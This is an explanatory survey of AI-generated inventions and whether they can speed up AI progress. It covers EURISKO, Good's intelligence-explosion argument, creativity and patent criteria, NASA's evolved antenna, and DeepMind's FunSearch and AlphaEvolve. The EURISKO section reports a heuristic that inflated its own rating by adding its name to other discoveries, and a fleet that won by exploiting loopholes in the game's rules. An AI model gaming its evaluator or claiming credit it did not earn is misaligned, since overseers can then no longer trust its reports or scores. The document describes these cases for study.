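# AI-generated inventions and whether they can advance AI itself

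## What an AI-generated invention is, and why forecasters ask about it

An AI-generated invention is a design, algorithm, proof or finding whose decisive content came from an AI system, regardless of who set the problem. Examples include antennas, drug candidates, mathematical proofs and chip circuits. Most do not affect AI itself, but a better circuit for the chips that train AI models makes the next model a little cheaper to train.

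People who forecast AI progress care about AI-generated inventions because, if AI systems can invent things that improve AI, and the improved systems invent more, each advance might help produce the next. How far to believe this depends partly on whether the AI supplies new ideas or speeds up research under human direction. News reports tend to describe both in the same words.

### Optimizing, inventing and discovering

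Optimizing means tuning a design whose form people have already supplied, for example by adjusting the thickness of a wing or the number of layers in a neural network. Inventing means producing a form that was not in the starting design. Discovering means finding out something that was already true, such as a theorem or what an enzyme does. Unlike a design, which has to work, a discovery only has to be true and may be of no use to anybody.

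One early program, EURISKO, did all of these. Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, set it to designing fleets for a space-war game. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program optimized the fleets by "gradual parameter adjustment", giving up a little agility each time in return for heavier armour. Then, in one simulated battle, a tiny, unarmoured and very nimble lifeboat outlived the rest of its fleet because no enemy weapon could hit it. EURISKO made it a design rule to include one such ship, an idea nobody had supplied. Lenat also gave the program descriptions of functions in Lisp, the programming language underlying it, and it worked out from examples that one test for equality was a special case of another. This was a modest discovery, since Lisp programmers already knew it.

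Optimizing and inventing differ in degree. The lifeboat, too, was only a combination of about fifty settings that the rules of the game allowed. It was more than tuning because it differed so much from the twenty large warships that Lenat had started with.

### How much of the work was human

Before an AI system can propose an invention, it needs a problem, a search space and an evaluator. The search space is the set of designs the system can propose. The evaluator scores each proposed design, and can be a proof checker, a test suite, a benchmark, a laboratory assay, a person or another model. A rough way to measure the human share of an invention is to count how many of these three things were chosen by people.

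At 3, people made all three choices and the machine searched. At 2, the machine also made one of the choices, for instance which question to pursue. At 1, people made only one choice, most likely the question. At 0, a system would pick its own question, decide what kinds of answer to consider and build its own test. The number doesn't measure quality, and a result with a share of 3 can still be startling. It also doesn't count how much people steer the search while it is running, which they did a lot with EURISKO.

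### AM and EURISKO

EURISKO was the first well-known program meant both to discover things and to improve its own methods of discovery. It grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), which Stanford accepted as Lenat's doctoral work in 1976. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a plain account of both programs. Lenat wrote 115 concepts from set theory into AM, along with several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to generalize a concept that had few examples. AM applied these rules repeatedly and got from sets to the natural numbers, then to addition, multiplication and divisors. A rule that favoured extreme cases led it to the primes, which have only two divisors, and then to a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum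 of two primes.

Mathematicians already knew all of this. After the first 200 or so new concepts, the share that were worthwhile fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat came to think that the choice of programming language had been lucky for AM. Each concept was a few lines of Lisp code, and AM made new concepts by changing the code. For example, replacing "set" with "list" throughout the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to short definitions often produce real mathematical concepts. Seen this way, Lenat wrote, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked". As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, blind changes stopped producing anything sensible.

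The obvious fix was to let the program find better heuristics itself. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that heuristics could work on heuristics. Lenat and Brown concede in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this proved much harder than it had looked. At first, each heuristic consisted of two blocks of code, an "if" and a "then", some of them over a page long, and changing them nearly always broke them. Results improved once Lenat split the blocks into dozens of small labelled slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

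EURISKO became famous for its result at a national tournament of the wargame Traveller, held on the July 4 weekend of 1981, in which each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet. EURISKO varied the fleet, tested the variants against one another in simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes, and kept the winners, together with any rule that seemed to account for the win. Johnson puts the total at some 10,000 battles. Repeatedly varying candidates and keeping those that score best is called evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs, uses the same process on a far larger scale.

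Nearly every other entrant brought about twenty agile ships, each built around one enormous gun. The game's designers had run a mathematical model and concluded that about twenty very large ships was best. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won all six rounds, and its second opponent resigned after some calculations, without firing a shot. The organizers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a quite different fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then said they would discontinue the tournaments if he won a third time.

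The wins were real, but Lenat himself attributed them to loopholes in the rulebook rather than insights into naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. A search finds whatever its evaluator scores highly, and here the evaluator was a hundred-odd pages of somewhat unrealistic rules.

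The program did worse at improving itself. It occasionally sped up its own code by replacing a slow equality test with a fast one, but most such swaps were useless or introduced bugs. Its changes to its own control code always led to bugs. In mathematics, it considered a thousand concepts over some 500 hours and produced 200 interesting ones, including 11 useful heuristics, but no powerful heuristic specific to the field. When one early heuristic reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000, Lenat found that it simply waited for a highly rated conjecture to appear and added its own name to the list of discoverers. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

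Someone also had to enter many more concepts and starting heuristics by hand for each new field. According to the article on EURISKO at LessWrong, an online forum, this is why Lenat moved on to Cyc, a vast database of commonsense knowledge that he worked on for the rest of his life.

Lenat credited himself with about 60% of EURISKO's 1981 win and the program with about 40%. Every morning he read the night's output, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited the program with all the innovative designs, and thought that neither he nor the program could have won alone. These are his own estimates, and he had an interest in the program looking good.

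Other people had doubts about AM. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram (2023) recalls that he met Lenat at the beginning of the 1980s, asked him what he had put in and what he had got out, and "came away unconvinced". In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as their case study of impressive software with unclear theoretical content, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Outsiders could not inspect EURISKO because Lenat kept its source code to himself, but after his death in 2023 a programmer found the code for both programs in a Stanford archive. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, another enthusiast has since run EURISKO with almost no changes. A working copy can show what the rules do, but it is much less likely to show what Lenat threw out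 on those mornings.

The Traveller fleet scores 3 on the scale of human share, with heavy steering as well, because Lenat chose the problem and entered the search space, and the published rules supplied the evaluator. AM scores closer to 2 because Lenat set the field and the standards of interest but let the program choose its own questions. The fleet is still the better example of an invention, since neither the other players nor the game's designers had come up with it, while AM mostly rediscovered known mathematics.

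### Good's argument

Where a program like EURISKO might lead, if it worked, was an old question by then. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, raised it in a report of 1959. Once a machine is good enough, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The version that everyone cites is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in three steps:

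1. Suppose that a machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines can do the same in their turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.

The process in the final step is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Yudkowsky, who popularized the term, reprints Good's passage and remarks that many people have since questioned it. The move from the first step to the second is hard to fault because it follows from the definition. The third step is the weak point. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the improvement may be small or slow, and each round may be harder than the one before. AM's falling hit rate is a small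 example of this, and the results of formal models of compounding depend on how much harder each round gets.

Good also assumed a machine that beats people at everything, while forecasters today usually ask about a weaker kind of AI, one that is better than people at some parts of AI research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the latest round of predictions that such AI is near to two events in November 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated with substantial uncertainty that AI assistance explained 80% of a recent speed-up at the AI company Anthropic. Days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Salvaggio is sceptical. He quotes a technical paper's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment",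 and argues that such signals exist for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but not for the whole of research. He therefore doubts that AI can fully replace people in the evaluator role described above.

### What goes into AI progress, and what people have counted

Making an AI model takes more than the design work Good described. It takes at least four inputs: compute (the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with models), data, algorithms and researchers' time. An invention could contribute to any of them. A better chip layout or a faster kernel (a small, heavily used program that carries out one operation on a chip) gives more compute for the money. A new learning rule or network design is algorithmic progress, meaning the same performance with less compute or better performance with the same compute. A new way of generating or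 filtering examples provides more or better data. Researchers' time is different because most of what saves it is ordinary help rather than invention. Code completion, for example, makes an engineer faster without contributing an idea.

Thomas Woodside, later at the Center for AI Safety, began keeping a public record of such cases in July 2022. Woodside (2022), in *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, gave seven, from game-playing systems that improve by playing against themselves to neural networks that help cool data centres. In December he followed it with eleven entries from that year alone, in *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022). Sorted by input, they look like this:

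| Input | Entries in the December 2022 list |
|---|---|
| Compute | Google's machine-designed accelerator chips; nearly 13,000 machine-generated circuits in NVIDIA's newest graphics processors; a compiler tuned by machine learning |
| Data | Five papers in which language models wrote, filtered or graded material for training language models |
| Algorithms | DeepMind's faster methods for multiplying matrices |
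| Researchers' time | Code completion for Google's engineers; an OpenAI model that helps people find flaws in other models |

Only three of the eleven are clearly inventions: the accelerators, the circuits and the matrix methods. The compiler might be a fourth. Most of the largest group, on data, consists of language models producing training material by following a procedure that people wrote.

By October 2023, the record had grown to 39 entries. The Center for AI Safety published it as *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) and cautioned that it was not exhaustive. Of the ten newest entries, three used a language model to write or refine prompts, and three used one to correct a model's output. Two made training data, one helped automate machine-learning experiments, and one had GPT-4 search for neural network designs.

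Woodside counted published cases in which AI improved an AI system or one of its inputs. He did not measure how large each gain was or how far it had spread, so having 39 entries rather than seven cannot show that AI progress had sped up. The difference may only reflect more people sending him papers. He described the July examples as recursive self-improvement already under way, but acknowledged that all of them relied on people. Most do not qualify under the stricter meaning, since a network that cools a data centre more cheaply, for example, does not get better at cooling as a result.

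Readers of the July post also disagreed about what the examples were evidence for. One argued that if AI progress will take off suddenly, there should be fewer AI-made gains beforehand, so each new gain is slight evidence against a sudden take-off. Another replied that people who expect a sudden take-off and people who don't had both expected gains of this size, and that neither group should change its mind much.

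### From a proposal to a faster next proposal

An entry on such a list bears on Good's third step only if five things happen in order. First, a system has to propose a candidate. Second, an evaluator has to test it. Third, somebody has to judge whether the gain is real, new and useful. Ideally they use a held-out test, which the system had no access to during its search, because the candidate may only have exploited flaws in the evaluator. Fourth, people have to adopt the invention, which for an AI method usually means checking that a gain found on small models also holds on large ones. Fifth, the adopted invention has to compound, by making the next inventions come sooner or cost less.

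A case can fail at any of these links. EURISKO's fleets got through proposal and testing and were judged in the tournament. There was also some compounding, because a heuristic from 1981, that the best design is usually nearly but not quite extreme, quickly led the program to a key ship for the 1982 fleet. It helped less outside Traveller, and Lenat went back to entering concepts by hand for each new field.

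## How to judge whether a machine's output is new, useful and creative

The three well-known sets of criteria for judging inventions are a philosopher's definition of creativity, a checklist that computer scientists use for machine-made results, and patent law. A design can meet one set and fail another. None of them measures whether an invention improves AI, so judging that requires separate tests.

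### Boden's definition of creativity

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, wrote for decades about whether computers can be creative. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, she defines a creative idea or artefact as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Something that lacks one of these qualities doesn't count. For example, the concept of numbers that are both odd and even was new to the program AM, but it was worthless because no such numbers exist. Making a wire slightly longer can give a new and better antenna, but the result isn't surprising.

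Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to whoever had it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody had ever had it before. The New Art Examiner's review of her book *Creativity & Art* notes that P-creativity matters more for understanding how creative surprise comes about. H-creativity matters more to a forecaster. AM's rediscovery of the primes is evidence of what AM could do, but mathematicians gained nothing from it. Even P-creativity is hard to establish with language models, because the idea may have been in the model's vast training text, which outsiders usually cannot search.

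Surprise and value also depend on who is judging. The same antenna may surprise a newcomer but not an engineer who has seen hundreds. Researchers can remove some of the bias, for instance by not telling expert raters which ideas came from a machine. But they can't measure surprise the way they can time a program.

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) also distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style or set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds something nobody had noticed, such as a new opening in chess. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. For example, when August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in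 benzene form a ring, he dropped the assumption that such molecules had to be open chains.

EURISKO's lifeboat was exploratory, since it stayed within the rulebook. But Boden's earlier paper *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) says there is no sharp boundary between exploring a space and transforming it, because exploring can include making small changes to the space. The more fundamental the change, the more surprising the results. She thinks AI can model all three kinds of creativity.

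### Koza's "human-competitive" results

John Koza, a computer scientist known for genetic programming (evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs), wanted a standard that did not depend on what AI researchers found impressive. His *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* requires a machine-produced result to earn the label on its own merits. The result must meet at least one of several criteria, many of which rely on the judgement of people outside AI, such as patent examiners or journal referees.

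The Humies, annual awards for results from evolutionary computation, have used this standard since 2004. There were eight criteria until the organizers cut them to four in 2026. Sorted by subject, the two versions in the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* are:

| Subject | Before 2026 | Since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Somebody once patented the result, or it improves on a patented invention, or it would be patentable today | It would be patentable today |
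| Published science | It matches or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new, or is publishable as new in its own right | A peer-reviewed journal has published it as new |
| Expert archives | It matches or beats a result in an archive that an international panel of experts maintains | No such criterion |
| Past achievements | It matches or beats something that was an achievement when first discovered | No such criterion |
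| Hard problems | It matches or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better, or it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | It beats the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty |
| Contests | It holds its own or wins against people or their programs | It wins |

Before 2026, a machine could meet the criteria by reinventing something that already existed. *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, a tally from Koza's field, includes 21 cases in which a program infringed an existing patent or duplicated what the patented invention did, and only 2 patentable new inventions. Reinvention is a fair test of ability, since a patent examiner had already accepted the original as inventive, but it gives people little they didn't already have. AM's rediscovery of prime numbers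 could arguably have qualified as a past achievement, but it would fail every criterion used since 2026. EURISKO's tournament win would still qualify under the current criteria.

At the first awards, the judges marked five of the eleven listed entries as not human-competitive. But entrants choose which criteria to claim and need to meet only one, so the label covers everything from a solved problem to a good score in a contest. The 2026 gold went to AutoNumerics-Zero, an automated search for better ways to compute mathematical functions, and one of the finalists was ShinkaEvolve, in which language models help to evolve programs.

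### Patents, and who counts as the inventor

Patent law has three main tests for the invention itself. Novelty means no earlier patent, publication or product contains it. Non-obviousness means a person with ordinary skill in the field would not have found it an obvious step from what came before. Utility means it has a practical use. British law has similar tests, with the last two named "inventive step" and "industrial application".

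Patent law's tests of novelty, non-obviousness and utility are close to Boden's conditions. Novelty is roughly H-creativity, except that an idea somebody had and never made public usually doesn't count against it. Non-obviousness depends on what would surprise an imaginary person of average skill in the field, rather than actual people. Utility is much easier to show than value, because an invention can be patentable and still be worse than what people already use. US law ignores how somebody arrived at an invention when deciding whether it was obvious, so using machine search doesn't count against it. But if the engineer of average skill now has AI tools, more designs become obvious, and it is unclear how much stricter the test should become.

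Who may be named as the inventor is a separate question. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested it in patent applications from 2018 onwards by naming his neural-network system, DABUS, as the inventor. He said it had come up with a food container and a flashing emergency light by itself. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a natural person can be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion under British law in December 2023. It said it was not deciding whether machine-made inventions should be patentable, and that Thaler's case might have gone differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS his tool. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not check whether inventions are new or inventive.

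Most people who use AI name themselves as the inventors, so the practical question is how much they must have contributed. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) answered it with three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab*, an older case about joint inventors. *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists them: an inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice, the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what the field already knows.

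The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. Its replacement, the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), uses the Pannu factors only to decide credit among several people. An AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with one has no joint inventor. The test for that person is conception, which means having an idea of the complete, working invention so definite and clear that building it takes only ordinary skill. The office accepts that AI systems can "generate ideas" but classes them with laboratory equipment and research databases. Examiners must reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor.

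Lawyers disagree about how much the November 2025 guidance changed. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it "a significant policy shift" and were still treating it as current in March 2026. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both the old and new versions rest on the same court decisions. They think a new administration wants examiners to read those decisions more generously.

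As written, the new test looks harder for somebody working alone to meet. If an AI system supplied the decisive content, its user may have started with only a goal, and under the guidance "a general goal or research plan" does not count as conception. But the patent office in practice presumes that the people named on the application are the real inventors, so a name on a patent is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

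### The ST5 antenna

In March 2006 NASA launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, on its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. Each carried an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and their colleagues, the engineers who developed the antenna, describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The antenna had to weigh under 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. It had to work on two frequencies without reflecting much of the signal back. Its gain, or signal strength in a given direction, also had to be at least that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions, at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees away from straight up. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe how they searched for one:

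1. From experience with wire antennas, the engineers settled on four identical arms around a central point, so the search only had to design one arm.
2. Each candidate was a small program with two kinds of command, one to add a piece of wire and one to turn. The program could branch, which gave the arm branches.
3. A simulator calculated how the finished antenna would perform. The score multiplied three penalties, for reflected signal, for weak gain and for the number of directions below the minimum, so lower was better.
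4. Since nobody bends wire perfectly, the simulator tried each design several times with small random errors, and only the worst score counted.
5. The search kept varying the better designs, in a population of 200.

The best program had up to a dozen turn commands in a row where two would have been enough. The antenna met the requirements in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, except that it reflected slightly too much signal, which the team attributed to the test equipment. SpaceNews reports that the initial design run took about 10 hours, while NASA's *Evolved Antenna* mentions days on a supercomputer.

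Then NASA changed the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also had to work at angles near straight up, where four symmetrical arms give no signal. The engineers switched the search to a single arm without branches and replaced one of the penalties with a penalty for uneven coverage. They had a new design in about four weeks, and that design flew on the mission.

Meanwhile, a contractor at New Mexico State University had designed an antenna by hand, with four wires wound in a helix. Linden and colleagues compared it with the evolved antenna on a model of the satellite, which has one antenna on top and one underneath. Two hand-designed antennas gave 38% efficiency, one of each gave 80%, and two evolved ones gave 93%. The comparison has some problems. The chart of the measurements labels the evolved antenna with a different design number from the one that flew. The contractor had designed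 the helix for the original orbit, which may explain part of the gap. The 93% arrangement never flew, because each satellite carried only one evolved antenna.

The claim to have beaten the human designers is weaker still for the first version. In their entry for the 2004 Humies, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that the contractor's antenna did not meet the mission requirements and theirs did. This is true, but according to their 2003 paper, NASA had also issued a "desired" specification asking for a stronger signal near the horizon. The contractor designed for that, and the mission managers were happy with the result. Lohn, Hornby and Linden did not aim for the stronger signal in their evolutionary search. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (2008), they make the weaker claim that the two antennas were "comparable in performance".

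The antenna does well by Boden's conditions. The team doubted that an expert would have produced such a shape, and the antenna was good enough to fly. This is exploratory creativity because the search stayed within the form that people had chosen. When the new orbit made that form useless, the engineers changed the search space, which was the closest the project came to a transformational step.

The antenna shared the gold award at the 2004 Humies. The team claimed three of the eight criteria then in use: that the result was publishable, that it matched or beat the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, and that the problem was indisputably difficult. Since 2026 a result has had to beat the human solution, not just match it. One mission's specification also isn't really a long-standing problem, so the antenna would now probably have to qualify as a patentable invention instead.

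The antenna would have a good chance of passing the patent tests, because its shape appears to have been new, was far from obvious, and worked. Microwave Journal's *JEM Engineering Builds Antenna for Space* calls Derek Linden "one of the inventors of this patented technology", which could refer to the antenna or to the method of evolving it. Under the 2025 guidance, his claim to the shape itself would be open to argument, because he and his colleagues had a goal and a search space before the search ran, but nobody had the bent wire in mind. On the scale of human share, the antenna scores 3, the same as EURISKO's fleet.

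### Can a search be creative if people set it up?

Many people would say that a human share of 3 rules out creativity by the machine. The objection goes back at least to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. In the antenna's case, the objection is that any creativity belongs to the engineers. They decided what an antenna could look like, so every shape the search could return was already implicit in their choice. They also decided what counted as good, which left only calculation to the machine.

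One reply is that this would rule out much human creativity too. NASA gave the contractor in New Mexico the same goal and size limits, and the contractor used standard design software and a known type of antenna. Composers who write fugues follow rules that other people made. Few people would deny that they are creative, so working within a given space can't disqualify the search.

The difficulty of finding a good design within the space also matters. For ST5 the team ran a second, simpler search, which described an arm with 12 numbers. If each number could take only ten values, there would be a trillion possible arms. The search kept 50 candidates, replaced half of them each round and stopped after at most 100 rounds, so it tried at most about 2,500 arms. The engineers had defined the set of possible arms but did not know which ones were good, and Lovelace's phrase about knowing how to order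 something doesn't really cover this case.

However, this reply is incomplete, because if good arms are common, finding one takes little skill, and most of the credit should go to whoever chose the space to search, as Lenat concluded about AM and Lisp. The ST5 team did not compare its searches with other methods, such as trying arms at random, so its results don't show how much the evolutionary part contributed. An experiment could settle that. By contrast, Boden regards whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer.

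Forecasters can mostly ignore the question of who gets the credit, since a faster program saves the same amount of compute either way. But the objection matters for the pace of progress, because when the orbit changed, the search could not continue until people gave it a new space to search and a new way to score results. If every advance needs that kind of help, progress can go no faster than people can provide it.

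### Four tests of usefulness to AI progress

An antenna can be new, patentable and award-winning without advancing AI. Four other tests matter more for inventions that are meant to improve AI.

The first test is whether the invention beats a well-tuned baseline at equal compute. A new training method has to be compared with the best existing one, with both tuned equally. Otherwise the gain may only reflect the extra effort spent on the new method. If the old method needs compute C₁ to reach a given performance and the new one needs C₂, the gain is C₁/C₂. A method that needs 80 units of compute instead of 100 has a gain of 1.25 and saves 20%. Training results vary by chance, so both methods need several runs.

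The amount of computing spent on the search also matters. Suppose an AI system uses 1,000 hours of computer time to find a kernel that cuts training time by 2%. The new kernel saves as much time as the search took once it has been used for training that would have taken 50,000 hours (1,000 divided by 0.02) with the old one. A company that trains large models all year would easily do that much training, but a small laboratory might never do so.

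The next test is whether a gain holds at larger scale. Researchers test most ideas on small models because large ones are too expensive to experiment on, and some gains shrink as models grow. Suppose a method saves 20% of compute in a small training run and 10% in one a hundred times larger. If the trend continues, the saving will be gone after another hundredfold increase. Researchers can detect such a decline by testing at three or four sizes instead of one, although the largest models may still be well beyond the largest test.

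Adoption by others is a good check on both of these, because people who put an invention into their own systems are risking their own money. It is stronger evidence when they had no part in making the invention. NVIDIA put its machine-generated circuits into processors that it sells, which is a serious commitment, but it was also the inventor. A lack of adoption is harder to interpret. The invention may not work, or it may not be worth the trouble of switching. Some companies also keep what they use secret.

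The last test is whether people would soon have found the invention anyway. If an AI system finds a 5% saving in January and engineers would have found it in July, the system contributes only six months of that saving. This test resembles the patent test of non-obviousness, but it depends on when people would have found the invention. If enough people are working on a problem, they can be within a few months of finding a step that is far from obvious.

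Evidence of how far a machine was ahead of human researchers is indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the machine. A long record of failed human attempts suggests that the machine was well ahead. If another group publishes the same idea a few weeks later, the machine probably wasn't far ahead. Sometimes a supposedly new result turns out to be in an old paper, which means the machine wasn't ahead at all. The hardest cases to judge are problems that few people had tried, because anyone who looked might have found an answer easily.

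## How a machine proposes a design and tests it

Most AI-generated algorithms come from the same evolutionary search loop that produced EURISKO's fleets and the ST5 antenna. The biggest change is where the proposals come from. In older evolutionary search, people wrote the rules for altering a candidate, and the program applied them more or less at random. This works well enough for bending an antenna wire, but a random change to half a page of code nearly always breaks it, as Lenat found with AM. Researchers get around this either by turning the problem into a game that a neural network can learn to play or by having a language model write the changes.

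### AlphaTensor's game

Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), so a faster method could make AI cheaper to train and run. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. His method multiplies sums of entries, such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂), and combines the seven products so that the unwanted terms cancel. It takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it isn't worth using when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can also be blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them, so saving one multiplication outweighs the extra additions.

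In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. Its system AlphaTensor starts with a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products of entries the answer must contain. For 4×4 matrices, the grid has 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096, numbers. Each move subtracts a pattern that a single multiplication can produce, and the game ends when every number in the grid is zero. The moves then form a correct method for multiplying matrices, and fewer moves mean fewer multiplications. AlphaTensor learned to play by trial and error, much as DeepMind's earlier systems had learned chess and Go.

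Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but only in an arithmetic where 0 and 1 are the only numbers and 1 + 1 = 0. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced a later system, reports that AlphaTensor found no improvement for any other kind of 4×4 matrix. AlphaTensor's game also fits only this problem, so finding a different kind of algorithm would require a different game.

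### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, has a language model write the changes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of it on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points, each with coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line. Lines that run off one edge come back on the opposite one. In two dimensions, a cap set can have up to four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the 6,561 points form far too many collections to check one by one.

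FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a large cap set, instead of looking for the set itself. It works like this:

1. **Specification.** The researchers write an evaluator that checks a set and counts its points. They also write a skeleton, a program that keeps adding the point with the highest priority, as long as it doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns the priorities. To begin with, this gives every point the same priority.
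2. **Store.** All working programs go into a store divided into "islands", populations that develop separately. Every four hours FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the others. This gets rid of populations that are stuck.
3. **Parents.** FunSearch picks an island at random and takes two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
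4. **Change.** The prompt shows the two programs as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, followed by the heading of an empty version 2. The language model fills in version 2.
5. **Scoring.** The evaluator runs the new program. FunSearch discards it if it is too slow, uses too much memory or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise adds it to the island its parents came from.

FunSearch groups programs with identical scores on every input into clusters. The chance of picking a cluster with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is an adjustable number called the temperature. At T = 1, a cluster is 2.7 times as likely to provide a parent as one that scores a point lower, and at T = 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up and then resets it, so the search alternates between trying a wide range of programs and concentrating on the best.

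FunSearch used a fast language model with no special training on the problem, and each result took about a million samples from the model. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large, so a team that had tried it once would most likely have concluded that it didn't work.

Because the output is a program, people can read it and learn from it. On a related problem, one program raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike, so they restricted the search to sets with this symmetry. The restricted search reached much larger cases and raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains. As with the antenna, much of the gain came after people changed the search space.

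### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses the same loop on much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One function in Python, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips at once |
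| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Large, with better results from better models |
| What it optimizes | One score | One or several scores |

The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is usually a Python function that returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve may change only the blocks of code that the user marks.

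Each prompt contains the program to improve, some earlier programs with their scores, and any background the user wants to add, such as equations or research papers. The language model replies with edits that give the exact lines to find and their replacements. In one example, the starting program trains a small network to classify images, and the current version gets 86.2% of them right. The model's reply notes that the network may be too small and replaces its three main blocks with six. The edits come from two versions of Google's Gemini model, a faster one that provides many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally provides better ones.

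Scoring a candidate can take around 100 hours of computer time, so AlphaEvolve does it in stages, starting with easy tests. If a one-hour test eliminates 95% of candidates, scoring 1,000 of them takes 6,000 hours (1,000 for the first stage and 5,000 for the 50 that remain) instead of 100,000. However, this method rejects candidates that do badly on small tests but would have done well on large ones.

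AlphaEvolve selects programs for variety as well as score. Its store combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. A program that is not the best overall may still contain an idea that helps later. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs that rank near the top go back into the store.

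In outline, the whole loop is:

```
store = [starting program and its scores]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose from store   # favour high scores and variety
    prompt = problem + background + examples + parent
    edits  = language_model(prompt)
    child  = parent with edits applied
    for each test, easiest first:
        run child on the test
        if it fails or scores badly: drop it
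    if child passed every stage: add child and its scores to store
return the best program in store
```

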